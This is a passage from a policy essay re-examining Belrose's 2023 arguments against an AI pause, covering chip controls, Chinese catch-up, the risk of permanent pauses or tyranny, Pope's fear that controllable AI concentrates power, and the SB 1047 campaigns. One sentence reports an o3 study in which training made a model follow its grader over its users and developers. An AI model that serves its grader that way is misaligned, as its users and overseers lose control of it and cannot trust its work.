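The much stricter rule on renting came ten months later. So enforcement has been erratic rather than steadily declining, which fits Belrose's broader warning that a pause would be fragile in the face of "the vagaries of real-world politics". A pause would need consistent enforcement for years, and chip controls have not had that, even with support from people who simply want to stay ahead of China.

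### Researchers, investment and the Chinese gap

Belrose also predicted that the least safety-conscious researchers would switch to labs based in countries without a pause. They might not have to leave home, since they could work remotely. The prediction is plausible because people who see little danger in AI would have the least reason to accept a ban on their work. There has been no pause yet, so no one knows how many researchers would switch. The damage would also depend on chips, because researchers who join a foreign lab can't train a frontier model without enough computing power.

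Governments have invested heavily in AI without a pause. Chatham House reports that Chinese AI investment was set to grow by 48% in 2025, to $98 billion, while private AI investment in the United States reached $110 billion. Opponents of a pause predicted that governments outside it would invest more to get ahead while they could. A pause might encourage China to spend still more, but that would add to a race already under way.

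The countries that joined a pause would lose more or less depending on the size of their lead. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and in late 2026 they were some months behind the strongest American models, which fits Amodei's estimate of the American lead. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

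Belrose assumed that other countries would keep improving their AI during a pause at "a steady but somewhat reduced pace". The size of that reduction affects how long an American lead would last. If American labs stopped with a nine-month lead, a rival that kept its old pace would catch up in nine months, and one at half its old pace would take eighteen.

Recent events suggest that the reduction could be large. Chinese developers have relied partly on distillation, training a model on answers from a more capable one, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been making this harder. The Business Times reports that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because the safeguards had become more effective. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the US government and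 American companies are clamping down on tactics that Chinese developers have long relied on.

If American labs paused, they would stop producing stronger models for other labs to distil. A Chinese lab could still use the existing models to catch up, but would then have to make further progress by itself. This is a reason to expect followers to slow down as they reach the frontier, although distillation explains only part of their progress and nobody knows how well they would do without it. A pause would still let them catch up, which is the main point of Belrose's objection.

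### Loopholes and permission for safety research

Belrose expected legal labs to exploit the definition of a frontier model, for example by building models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that used them more efficiently. Z.AI did something like this in November 2026, though not to evade a pause, when it released GLM-5.4. The model has 750 billion parameters, and Z.AI said that a new design allowed it to match models with two to three trillion. A limit of one trillion parameters would permit GLM-5.4 but forbid the models it is supposed to match.

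This prediction has held up well, but it is mainly an argument against a definition that nobody can update. Manheim had the same concern and wanted a body with the power to revise the rules, because technology would quickly outpace a fixed policy. Such a body would be slower and more open to lobbying than a number written into law, but it could respond to a model like GLM-5.4.

Belrose's prediction that safety research would need government approval is harder to assess. Manheim said that no ban would stop safety research or academic work on existing models, as long as it did not involve building dangerous systems. That condition would probably require permits, because somebody would have to decide whether a proposed experiment would build a dangerous system, and researchers might have to wait for the decision. The delay could be small if officials reviewed only new large training runs, but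 serious if they reviewed every study that might improve a model.

### Hostility between states

Some items on Belrose's list concern war. If people in pausing countries strongly supported the pause, their governments might be tempted to attack countries that continued their research. Belrose quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Belrose also expected the pausing countries to quarrel, perhaps violently, about when to resume.

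Alexander thought governments had options short of open war, and mentioned Israel's "creative" efforts to slow Iran's nuclear programme. He added that great powers using such methods against each other would risk a wider conflict.

So far the dispute over chips and technology has led to economic retaliation and bargaining. On 29 September 2025 the United States put into effect the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Ten days later China announced worldwide export controls on rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each side agreed to suspend its measure, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The American rule was in force for six weeks before its suspension.

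The dispute over the Affiliates Rule is mildly reassuring about the risk of war, but less so about whether a pause could be enforced. A country under pressure to join a pause could threaten to withhold something its rivals need, and they might ease the pressure in return. The dispute is also a limited guide, because a demand that China stop developing frontier AI would threaten it far more than the rule did.

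### Nuclear weapons, ozone and cloning

In the comments under Belrose's essay, Monroe and Manheim argued over whether countries had ever given up a technology as useful as AI. Monroe thought the history of nuclear weapons showed that countries would not. In Monroe's account, the great powers built enormous arsenals despite knowing the danger, and they signed arms treaties later, when they were tired of paying for the weapons. Monroe also thought that countries that gave up nuclear weapons or programmes, such as Ukraine and Taiwan, had reason to regret it.

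Manheim drew the opposite lesson from the same history. He cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the American–Soviet arms agreements SALT and START. He said these treaties had mostly contained the weapons without creating a world government. He also doubted that anyone thought the NPT was plausible when governments first proposed it.

The record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) can be read either way. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece against a pause, counts five recognised nuclear powers when the treaty was ratified and four more since, and mostly credits American power with keeping the number down. Nine is few compared with the number of countries that could have built a bomb. But the treaty let the original five keep their weapons. An equivalent for AI would let the United States and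 China keep building frontier models while stopping everyone else, which is not what pause advocates want. SALT and START are closer precedents for a pause because they restrained the leading powers, although only after those powers had built large arsenals.

Monroe then offered to bet up to $1,000 that Manheim could not name a powerful technology, useful in the short term for profit or war, that the world had effectively banned in the previous 150 years. Manheim named chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals that industry had used widely and had to replace with more expensive alternatives. Manheim also named human cloning, which a United Nations declaration opposes despite its possible uses in science and medicine, but admitted that neither example was quite what Monroe had in mind.

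The phase-out of CFCs is a better precedent than the restrictions on human cloning, because companies gave up something profitable. But they could still make refrigerators with other chemicals, whereas a country that stops at GPT-4 has no other way to get what a stronger model offers. Cloning has fewer commercial and military uses than AI, so governments gave up less, and the UN declaration on cloning is not binding. Manheim's best answer was that he wanted to ban only untested and dangerous systems, so countries would give up less than if they abandoned AI altogether. How much less depends on whether developers can show that a strong system is safe, and Manheim thought nobody yet knew how to do that.

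Manheim also argued that treaties can help even when they fall short. His example was the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war. It did not prevent the Second World War, but he credited it with a huge change. He could hardly think of a treaty that had backfired, though he acknowledged that a weak treaty might prevent a stronger one later.

In a post on the EA Forum on 22 September 2023, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Manheim wrote that Monroe had convinced him a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued from the nuclear analogy. He still rejected Monroe's claim that a moratorium would require "a series of extremely improbable events happening simultaneously", because he thought countries would want to preserve the status quo.

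That last idea has not fared well, because the leading countries have mostly tried to get ahead, and those that expect to win have little reason to support a pause that applies to everyone.

### International agreement by late 2026

Supporters of a pause have since worked out their plans in more detail. In August 2025, Aaron Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* presented a draft treaty that he and colleagues at MIRI were writing for this purpose. Governments have not taken up anything so strict.

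On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that month that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. On 23 November, Al Jazeera reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He did not ask for a pause, and his call does not bind any government.

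Three years later, Belrose's doubts about a worldwide agreement look well founded. The Paris Call asks far less of its signatories than a pause would, and neither of the two leading AI powers joined it. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, calls it a "fragile assumption" that the world still has the political capacity to stop. Cleobury (2024), in *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, sees poor prospects for new arms treaties but suggests that states could voluntarily suspend particular military activities instead. A voluntary suspension is easier to start than a treaty, but it gives rivals the opportunity that worried Belrose.

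A deal between the United States and China alone may be less far-fetched. Leicht writes in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the United States is unlikely to want any international arrangement on AI beyond bilateral "deal-making". The two governments did make such a deal over export controls and rare earths. Together they spend more on AI than the rest of the world, so an agreement between them could cover most frontier development for some years even if not every government signed it. Each would still have to let the other monitor its data centres, which neither has agreed to do.

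## The claim that a pause could become permanent and concentrate power

Belrose would have opposed a pause even if the United States and China had agreed to stop training stronger models and could check on each other. Such an agreement would greatly weaken Belrose's third objection, because developers would have few other places to go. But Belrose also feared that the system enforcing the pause would become a permanent world tyranny.

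In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose referred readers to Barnett's and Pope's essays from the September debate rather than arguing for this claim directly. The essays make quite different arguments, and Pope's supports the claim less than the citation suggests.

### Temporary bans that lasted

Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm. His essay is about the risk that a pause meant to be brief would go on indefinitely, as some earlier moratoria did.

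| Halt | What followed |
|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research (combining genes from different organisms), 1974 | Biologists agreed on safety rules and resumed the work |
| Genetic screening in the United States (a partial halt), 2013 | Regulators later relaxed it |
| Gain-of-function research in the United States, 2014 | The government resumed funding after about three years |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1958 | A 1963 treaty banned them |
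| Human cloning and changes to the human germline | Many countries keep bans with no end date |
| German nuclear reactors, 2011 | A three-month halt became part of a full phase-out |

Barnett also counted restrictions that fall short of an explicit ban as a pause. American law allows companies to build nuclear power plants, but nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, and he partly blamed regulators who could keep adding requirements. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no predictable end date would similarly hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. Advanced AI here means AI that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work.

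Two of his examples support the claim less than they seem to. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed tests in 1961, before the treaty, which still allowed underground tests. Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. In both cases, governments made a separate decision to adopt a lasting rule, and an AI pause might also need one to become permanent.

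The recombinant DNA moratorium ended because biologists agreed on what counted as safe. Barnett doubted that people could reach such an agreement about AI. Many people who fear AI worry that it will hide its intentions, and he knew of no way to prove that a system was not doing so. If the law required proof, he thought developers might need decades or even centuries to provide it. The hardware overhang would also make a pause harder to end, because the longer it lasted, the larger the jump in capability people would expect afterward, and the more reason they would have to extend it.

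Campaigners have since moved towards open-ended demands, as Barnett expected. The Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, but its 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence sets conditions for lifting the ban but no end date. A September 2026 post listed under *AI moratorium* on the EA Forum announces a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. These are only proposals. The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were meant to be short, but a company that sells AI models has a strong reason to resume training that a government may lack.

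### What it would take to keep a pause going

Barnett expected a long pause to need increasingly harsh enforcement as training AI became cheaper. He estimated that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, roughly what a human brain performs in 30 years if it performs 10^15 a second. That much computing cost around $1 million in 2023.

Nobody knew how to train such an AI so cheaply, but methods and chips were both improving. The price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result about every nine months. If both trends continued, with prices halving every 2.5 years, the cost of reaching a given capability would fall over five years by a factor of

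2^(5/2.5) × 2^(5/0.75) ≈ 4 × 100 = 400

A $1 million training run would then cost about $2,500. A strict ban would slow both trends, but it would have to slow them everywhere. If governments made chips ten times as expensive but chips kept improving at the old rate, prices would return to their original level in seven to ten years. Algorithmic progress would be even harder to slow because small teams find and publish many of the improvements. Barnett thought stopping this would mean policing what people normally regard as free speech.

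Barnett compared enforcing a pause to closing tax havens, which survive although most governments oppose them, because each haven gains from staying open. A country that broke an AI pause might gain far more. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a world government with intrusive surveillance, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join. He also feared that the damage would outlast the pause, much as East and West Germans still vote differently decades after reunification.

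Barnett admitted that he was uncertain about all this. He agreed that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thought the evidence fell well short of that. He was more sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences to deploy powerful systems, though he said a lot would depend on the details. As in his own example of nuclear power, licensing amounts to a ban if regulators almost never grant licences.

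### Replies to the tyranny argument

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called it "silly" to worry about world dictatorship. He argued that global treaties fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work, as with the Kyoto climate agreement. Many ordinary people dislike AI enough to support a ban, but he expected them to stop supporting it once it affected their laptops and gaming computers.

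In a comment on Barnett's essay, Zach Stein-Perlman similarly argued that people and states would almost certainly give up on a pause before accepting totalitarian rule. Barnett replied that about a quarter of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, and that political units have grown larger throughout history. This is evidence that tyranny is common, but not that a treaty on AI chips would cause it.

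Barnett's better answer was that campaigning for an indefinite pause is a bad idea whether such a pause is impossible or merely dangerous. Stein-Perlman agreed that an indefinite pause was the wrong goal, but said most of the benefit of pushing for a pause came from shorter ones. Barnett's argument is weak against shorter pauses, because inspectors could concentrate on large data centres for the first several years and would need to watch ordinary computers only much later.

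The treaty Scher presented in 2025 describes more concretely what enforcement might involve. An international body would monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict research. Counting chips in data centres is similar to ordinary arms control, but the limits on research are closer to what Barnett feared, especially because Scher acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

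Alexander took the risk of a permanent pause more seriously than the risk of tyranny. He wrote that people a century ago would have said only a very competent police state could stop Californians from building houses, yet California has more or less done it with local rules. Barnett answered by email that the Supreme Court upheld zoning in 1926 and that critics at the time did fear this outcome. He added that a housing ban can work despite exceptions, but an American ban on AI achieves little if somebody can train the same model in Switzerland.

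Alexander still didn't expect a pause to last for decades, but he had often seen governments effectively ban things by making them annoying, so he settled on "maybe". The possibility of a permanent pause worried him because he saw AI as one of the few technologies that could prevent other disasters. He estimated that without AI, there was a more than 50% chance that civilisation would be destroyed or in steep decline within a hundred years, compared with a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world. He concluded that short, carefully designed pauses could be worthwhile but an endless one would be terrible.

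In the takeaways post that Alexander quotes, David Manheim was "very much not convinced" that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant. That seems true, but people may never agree that a policy is irrelevant. Germans still disagreed about whether nuclear power was dangerous when the country's last reactors closed. Barnett persuaded Manheim that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. In a comment on Barnett's essay, Manheim wrote that he wanted a moratorium to lead to permanent limits on any system that developers could not rigorously show to be safe. The two men therefore disagreed less about how long restrictions might last than about whether lasting restrictions would be bad.

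Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, considers when to launch superintelligence from the point of view of people alive today. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including that it could become permanent or that its control system could turn totalitarian. These risks depend on the kind of pause. If a leading lab stops by itself, both are small, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium is riskier, particularly if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatises AI. A tightly enforced worldwide ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent because nobody can continue elsewhere, but loose enforcement would leave AI to the least cooperative states.

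Belrose's argument that a worldwide pause would either fail or risk tyranny depends on this trade-off. The argument applies most strongly to a long worldwide ban and hardly at all to a lab that uses its own lead to pause. In many of his scenarios, Bostrom favours quickly reaching the ability to build superintelligence, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. His agreement with Barnett is not evidence that the optimists influenced him, since Barnett's most vivid picture of a surveillance state came from an older essay by Bostrom.

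### Barnett's later case for speed

By January 2026, Barnett had gone from opposing long pauses to favouring faster development. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) still argues that society-wide caution usually requires coercion, and he prefers a "presumption of liberty". But tyranny is now a minor theme, and most of the essay is about people who will die of disease and old age if AI-driven medicine arrives late.

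Barnett would accept a one-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that reduced it by one point, because nearly a billion people who could otherwise have been saved might die in the meantime. On his figures, each year of delay leads to about 100 million such deaths. With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk represents 80 million expected deaths, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.25 points.

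That calculation assumes AI would save nearly everyone who would otherwise die, and it leaves out future generations. If a pause could halve Alexander's 20% risk, Barnett's figures would justify a delay of up to eight years. He reaches the opposite conclusion because he thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly change it.

He bases the second belief on aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics, which became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems they found. A commenter, titotal, agreed that societies learn this way but pointed out that adapting is harder when a technology changes very quickly. Belrose made a similar point about sudden jumps in AI capability, so the argument from experience supports steady progress better than acceleration.

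In 2023, Barnett feared that stopping AI could lead to a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime. In later comments on the EA Forum, he still calls such a regime an important source of existential risk, but there he worries that a government could create one by getting ahead in technology. He says that China currently seems more likely than the United States to create one. He would therefore prefer the United States to win a technological arms race, although he favours cooperation and compromise over aggressive racing.

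### Why controllable AI could concentrate power

Pope's essay is about this second danger. It starts from the claim that AI is much easier to control than people are. His case includes the white-box argument, but it covers every method of control that an employer or government might use.

A developer can try thousands of lies, threats and promises on copies of a model that remember none of them, whereas someone who lies to an employee risks being found out. AI researchers also routinely do the equivalent of putting electrodes in workers' brains to make them more devoted, which employers are not allowed to do.

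Pope expected these methods to improve quickly because the research scales well. Researchers can reset a model between tests and don't need its consent. Spending $50 million to make one person perfectly obedient would be a poor investment, but spending it on an AI could be a bargain because the owner could copy the result as often as they liked.

He also thought large organisations would gain the most, since the surest way to build a more capable model was to spend more on it. But he saw an important counterweight in the fact that running a model costs far less than training it, so once an AI has learned a skill, millions of people can use it cheaply.

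*All Watched Over* (2026) gives a more recent version of Pope's concern. It observes that AI systems are growing and moving into ever larger data centres, and that the few who can afford them might capture all of the economic value they create. It describes concentration of power as possibly the "default path", though its concern includes power held by AI itself as well as by its owners.

Today, even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and engineers who can refuse to cooperate. Alexander summarised Pope's fear as AIs being "more loyal flunkies than humans", which would let people buy obedient intelligence directly. Pope thought societies might never recover from the most extreme concentration of power. He believed a model no more capable than GPT-4 could already search people's messages for forbidden opinions, and that collecting the messages was the harder part. A more advanced system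 might simulate how a particular person's beliefs change, then test messages on the simulation until it found persuasive ones.

Pope worries less about rogue AI because he thinks AI is easy to control, but that ease of control is also the source of the danger he fears most. A dictator could not rely on an army of AI systems that might disobey. Research that makes AI more controllable would remove this obstacle, whether or not the research happens during a pause. The o3 study complicates Pope's view, because training made that model follow its grader more than its users or developers. But such a model could still serve a dictator who ran the grader well.

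### Which rules Pope would support

Pope said he did not see all regulation as a step towards authoritarianism. He thought a pause that affected every leading lab equally would very likely reduce the concentration of power, because others could catch up. A pause that covered only half of the leading labs would probably increase it, because the rest could pull ahead. He guessed that slower hardware progress would also help smaller organisations. He thought regulation might even reduce concentration on average, because the countries most worried about AI tended to be richer and would probably adopt the strictest rules. China was his main exception, because it was advanced in AI, very authoritarian and optimistic about the technology.

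Pope counts the spread of power as a benefit, which is in some tension with Belrose's use of the essay, since Belrose considers it a harm when developers outside a pause catch up. They can both be right, because a developer that catches up might care less about safety and still weaken a monopoly.

Pope does support Belrose on the danger of giving officials too much discretion. He imagined a panel that had to approve every new use of AI and could refuse one for being inappropriate or threatening jobs. People would fight to control the panel, and it would have good reason never to admit that anyone had solved alignment. He compared this to a government power to disconnect any computer from the internet, which might have seemed minor in the internet's early days but would be a powerful tool of censorship now.

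He wanted regulators to base their decisions only on specific, narrowly defined safety grounds, measured as objectively as possible. He also wanted laws against using AI for mass censorship, a right for people to refuse to let AI simulate them, and an appeals process for regulatory decisions. Finally, he wanted to prevent lasting gaps between the AI available to the public and the AI available to the wealthy, political elites or security services.

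Frontier regulation could pass or fail Pope's test depending on how it treats smaller developers. A $10 million safety test, for example, would be trivial for a company that spends billions on training but could stop a university from building a model. Exempting small models would avoid much of this problem. But a rule that permits frontier training only at a few trusted firms would create the lasting gap that Pope wanted to prevent, even if those firms were unusually careful.

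### From concentration to open weights

Open weights are an obvious way to narrow that gap, because no company or agency can then decide who may use a model. EleutherAI was already releasing models for other reasons before the September debate, so for Belrose and colleagues the fear of concentrated power was another argument for doing so.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) sets out the choice between control and distribution. Some risks of advanced AI are a reason to restrict open models and limit access to the most capable systems. Concentration of power is a reason to spread AI widely, so a policy that reduces one danger can increase the other. The optimists favored distribution partly because they thought AI was unlikely to escape human control. Their 1% estimate left out deliberate misuse, the risk that open weights are most likely to increase.

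Many people with controllable AI would not necessarily keep one another in check. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes expected the outcome of a contest between well-supervised and power-seeking AI to depend partly on regulation and on whether attack or defence was easier. Wide access makes everyone safer if defence is easier, but makes a catastrophe more likely if one person can do enormous damage before anyone responds.

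Open weights also spread power less evenly than they seem to. A model the size of GLM-5.4 needs about 750 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes one byte, so running a single copy requires at least ten Nvidia H100 chips. A university could run one copy, but a government or large company could run many thousands. Pope's own example of censorship also applies to open models. If GPT-4's abilities are enough to monitor a population, open models at that level are available to every authoritarian government, including those that could never have built one.

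Manheim also objected, in a comment on Barnett's essay, that people can remove the safety features from an open model. No regulator can recall such a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Barnett feared that governments would find a pause hard to end, but they can at least repeal the law imposing it.

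## What the optimists and EleutherAI did in campaigns over AI rules

In 2023 and 2024, legislators in Brussels and California drafted rules for AI developers. Like the AI optimists, campaigners who opposed those rules or wanted to change them often praised open models, warned about concentrated power and called fears of AI exaggerated. These ideas all had other supporters, so the resemblance does not show that the campaigners had read Belrose or Pope.

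The clearest sign of a link would be an optimist signing a campaign's letters or testifying for it, although that would not show that the optimist persuaded anyone else. Campaigners who cite the optimists' work have at least come across it. Campaigners who make the same technical argument, such as that training removes unwanted aims, may have taken it from the optimists, or both groups may have taken it from published research. Reaching the same conclusion from different premises is almost no evidence of influence. Campaigners also can't have taken an argument from the optimists if they used it before the optimists did.

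### What SB 1047 would have required

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The text changed several times before the legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the June version in detail.

Until 2027, the bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. GPT-4 fell well below that. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to name tests that would give "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk of a critical harm. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess it and add safeguards.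 From 2028, the developer would also have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their biggest customers were and what those customers planned to train.

The bill's critical harms were:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
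- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from an AI that, acting by itself, did something that would be a serious or violent felony for a person
- other harms of similar severity

Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling any of these. The state's Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations. A court could also order a developer to shut down or delete a model, but only if harm had occurred or a threat to public safety was imminent.

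The committee stressed that the bill did not require licences or ban models above a certain size. Much of Belrose's case against a pause did not apply, because developers could keep training larger models. No hardware overhang would build up, and safety researchers at the leading labs would still have the newest models to study.

The bill was harder on open weights. A developer had to take reasonable precautions against harm from versions of its model that others had retrained using no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. That is about one and a half times the computation used to train GPT-4, so others could change an open model a great deal while its original developer remained responsible. The committee pointed out that the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, which addressed the fear of a compulsory kill switch in open models but not the worry about liability.

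An optimist could have supported much of SB 1047 without giving up the white-box argument. If alignment is easy, there is less reason to worry about an AI that commits felonies by itself, but weapons and cyberattacks usually involve a person who wants to cause harm, and the optimists' 1% estimate left out misuse.

### Pope's name on a list of opponents

The most direct link between the optimists and the campaign against SB 1047 is a web page from Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists opponents of the bill, including six "issue experts", one of whom is "Quintin Pope, Machine Learning Researcher". It quotes two of the six, Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation and Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI. Askonas objected that open-source developers would "assume indefinite liability for any adversarial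 re-training of their model". The page does not quote Pope or link to a statement from him.

Searches have found no other record of Pope writing, signing or saying anything about the bill. The association presumably had some reason to include Pope, such as a signature or a private message, but the list doesn't show what Pope objected to. The association also criticised provisions from an early draft, including a duty to certify under penalty of perjury that a model had no hazardous capability. Pope might have opposed that draft and viewed a later one more favourably.

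Pope's 2023 essay could support either side of the debate over SB 1047. In it, he asked regulators to act only on narrow safety grounds that they could measure objectively. SB 1047 relied on words such as "reasonable" and let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, change the computing threshold starting in 2027. Pope had reason to dislike that much discretion. But the bill's $100 million minimum exempted small labs, and developers who sold access to covered models had to publish uniform prices, which made it harder to favour some customers. The bill also planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would have given researchers some of the resources large companies have. These provisions would have helped spread power more widely, as Pope wanted.

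The listing is therefore decent evidence that Pope opposed some version of the bill, but very weak evidence that Pope's arguments influenced the campaign. Chamber of Progress mostly used its own arguments about start-ups, perjury and free speech.

### The coalition letter of June 2024

Ten people from think tanks and advocacy groups sent the legislature a joint letter against the bill. ALEC Action (2024), one of the groups, dates it to 14 June. The copy published by the International Center for Law & Economics lists the signatories, who do not include Pope or Belrose. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank whose senior fellow Adam Thierer signed the letter, published the same text under the title *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*.

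The signatories made four main objections, some of which resemble things Belrose had written about pauses.

| Objection in the letter | Nearest argument from the optimists |
|---|---|
| Developers would have to guarantee, before training, that nobody could misuse a model | None |
| Compliance would be expensive and could drive companies out of California | A pause would push AI work to other places |
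| The definition of a covered model is arbitrary, partly because computing power gets cheaper | Labs would exploit the definition of a frontier model |
| Liability would gradually phase out open models near the frontier, which safety researchers need | Alignment research needs capable models |

None of these objections depends on alignment being easy, and the complaint about guarantees is somewhat at odds with that idea. The signatories argued that developers cannot promise what a general-purpose model will do in other people's hands, whereas Belrose and Pope had argued that developers have extraordinary control over their models. Both claims can be true, because a model that reliably serves its users will also serve a malicious one. But a developer who finds AI easy to control should also find it easier to give reasonable assurance that a model will not commit crimes on its own.

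The letter also overstates what the bill demanded. In its April analysis of an earlier draft, the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that a developer who made an honest mistake about a model's safety would still comply if it promptly reported the error and stopped operating the model until it met the rules. Here the letter mainly criticised a "limited duty exemption" for models that a developer had judged safe. Four days after the letter's date, the Assembly committee considered amendments that removed the exemption, though the timing does not show that the letter caused the change.

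Belrose and the coalition reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Belrose had feared that AI work would move to people who cared less about safety. The coalition worried mainly about innovation and California's tax revenue, and its argument would apply equally to rules on other products, such as video games.

The objection about definitions is a better match. The signatories observed that a company could train a model above the cost limit and face regulation "in perpetuity", while a competitor trained a similar one for less six months later and faced none. This could happen near the limit, since on the price trend Belrose used, a $110 million training run would cost about $96 million six months later. Belrose had also warned that cheaper hardware and cleverer designs would undermine any fixed limit. But falling computing prices are common knowledge in the industry, so the signatories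 did not need Belrose to point them out.

The claim about safety research is the closest to the optimists' own case, but Belrose argued that researchers need models stronger than GPT-4, while the coalition argued that researchers outside the big companies need models they can download and study. SB 1047 would not have stopped OpenAI's own alignment team from studying OpenAI's latest model, so it threatened outside researchers' access rather than progress. The AI Alliance, a group of technology developers and users, similarly warned in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the bill would "thwart advancements in safety and security".

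### Opponents who dismissed the risk

Some opponents argued that the danger was not real. In a letter that the Senate committee quotes, Chamber of Progress wrote that the bill made developers "engage in speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, wrote that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected proven harms such as misinformation and discrimination, according to CalChamber (2024), the news service of the state's Chamber of Commerce.

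Chamber of Progress could have cited Belrose and Pope in support of this view, since they were machine-learning researchers who had explained at length why they expected AI to be controllable. But neither quotation contains their reasoning or any technical account of training. Chamber of Progress also went further than the optimists, who had called extinction a tail risk worth considering. The dispute was partly about which experts to believe. The Senate committee replied that the association was contradicting leading figures in AI, and cited the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks.

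After the bill passed, opponents asked the governor to veto it in an *Open Letter* with 228 signatures. The signatories included Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of e/acc. Belrose, Pope and Alex Turner did not sign, and no signatory listed EleutherAI as an affiliation. At least five of the signatories had also signed the June letter.

The letter says only that the bill would stifle open-source development, investment and small businesses. Some signatories added messages that went further. Joseph Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that open models are essential for AI research, "including work on AI safety". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, predicted that developers would copy one another's safety practices to avoid lawsuits, which would discourage better ones. His point is related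 to Belrose's worry that safety research would stop learning from experience, but it is about how lawyers and courts work and does not depend on how strong the available models are.

The final text was weaker than the June version. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, Anthropic was behind many of the last amendments, and the Frontier Model Division had disappeared. Lawmakers had also reduced CalCompute to a feasibility study. Eight organisations complained about this in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. They may have had tactical reasons to complain, but the reduction was a real loss for anyone who opposed the bill out of concern for small labs.

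### EleutherAI's letter on SB 1047

EleutherAI took part in the SB 1047 debate as an organisation. On 8 August 2024, it sent Wiener a joint letter with Hugging Face and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The letter, published by Mozilla (2024), lists no individual signatories.

They supported the goal of responsible AI, called themselves "strong proponents of effective AI regulation" and praised the plan for CalCompute. But they wanted major changes, including to the bill's "fundamental structure". They asked the legislature to define "reasonable assurance" more precisely, because the bill said only that it did not mean certainty. They wanted the definition of open source broadened to include models released with some restrictions on use. They also argued that developers could not responsibly certify what other people would do with a general-purpose tool, just as the maker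 of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

The three organisations were right that a developer of open models has little control over what users do. But the comparison is misleading because a word processor adds almost nothing to a kidnapper's abilities, while the bill was about models that might help somebody cause mass casualties. How much a developer should have to promise depends on how much the model adds to a user's abilities, which the developer can at least try to measure before release.

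They also predicted that start-ups, researchers and universities would soon exceed the computing threshold, and asked for clear rules requiring the state to update it in consultation with them. The request resembled David Manheim's call for limits that a regulator could revise.

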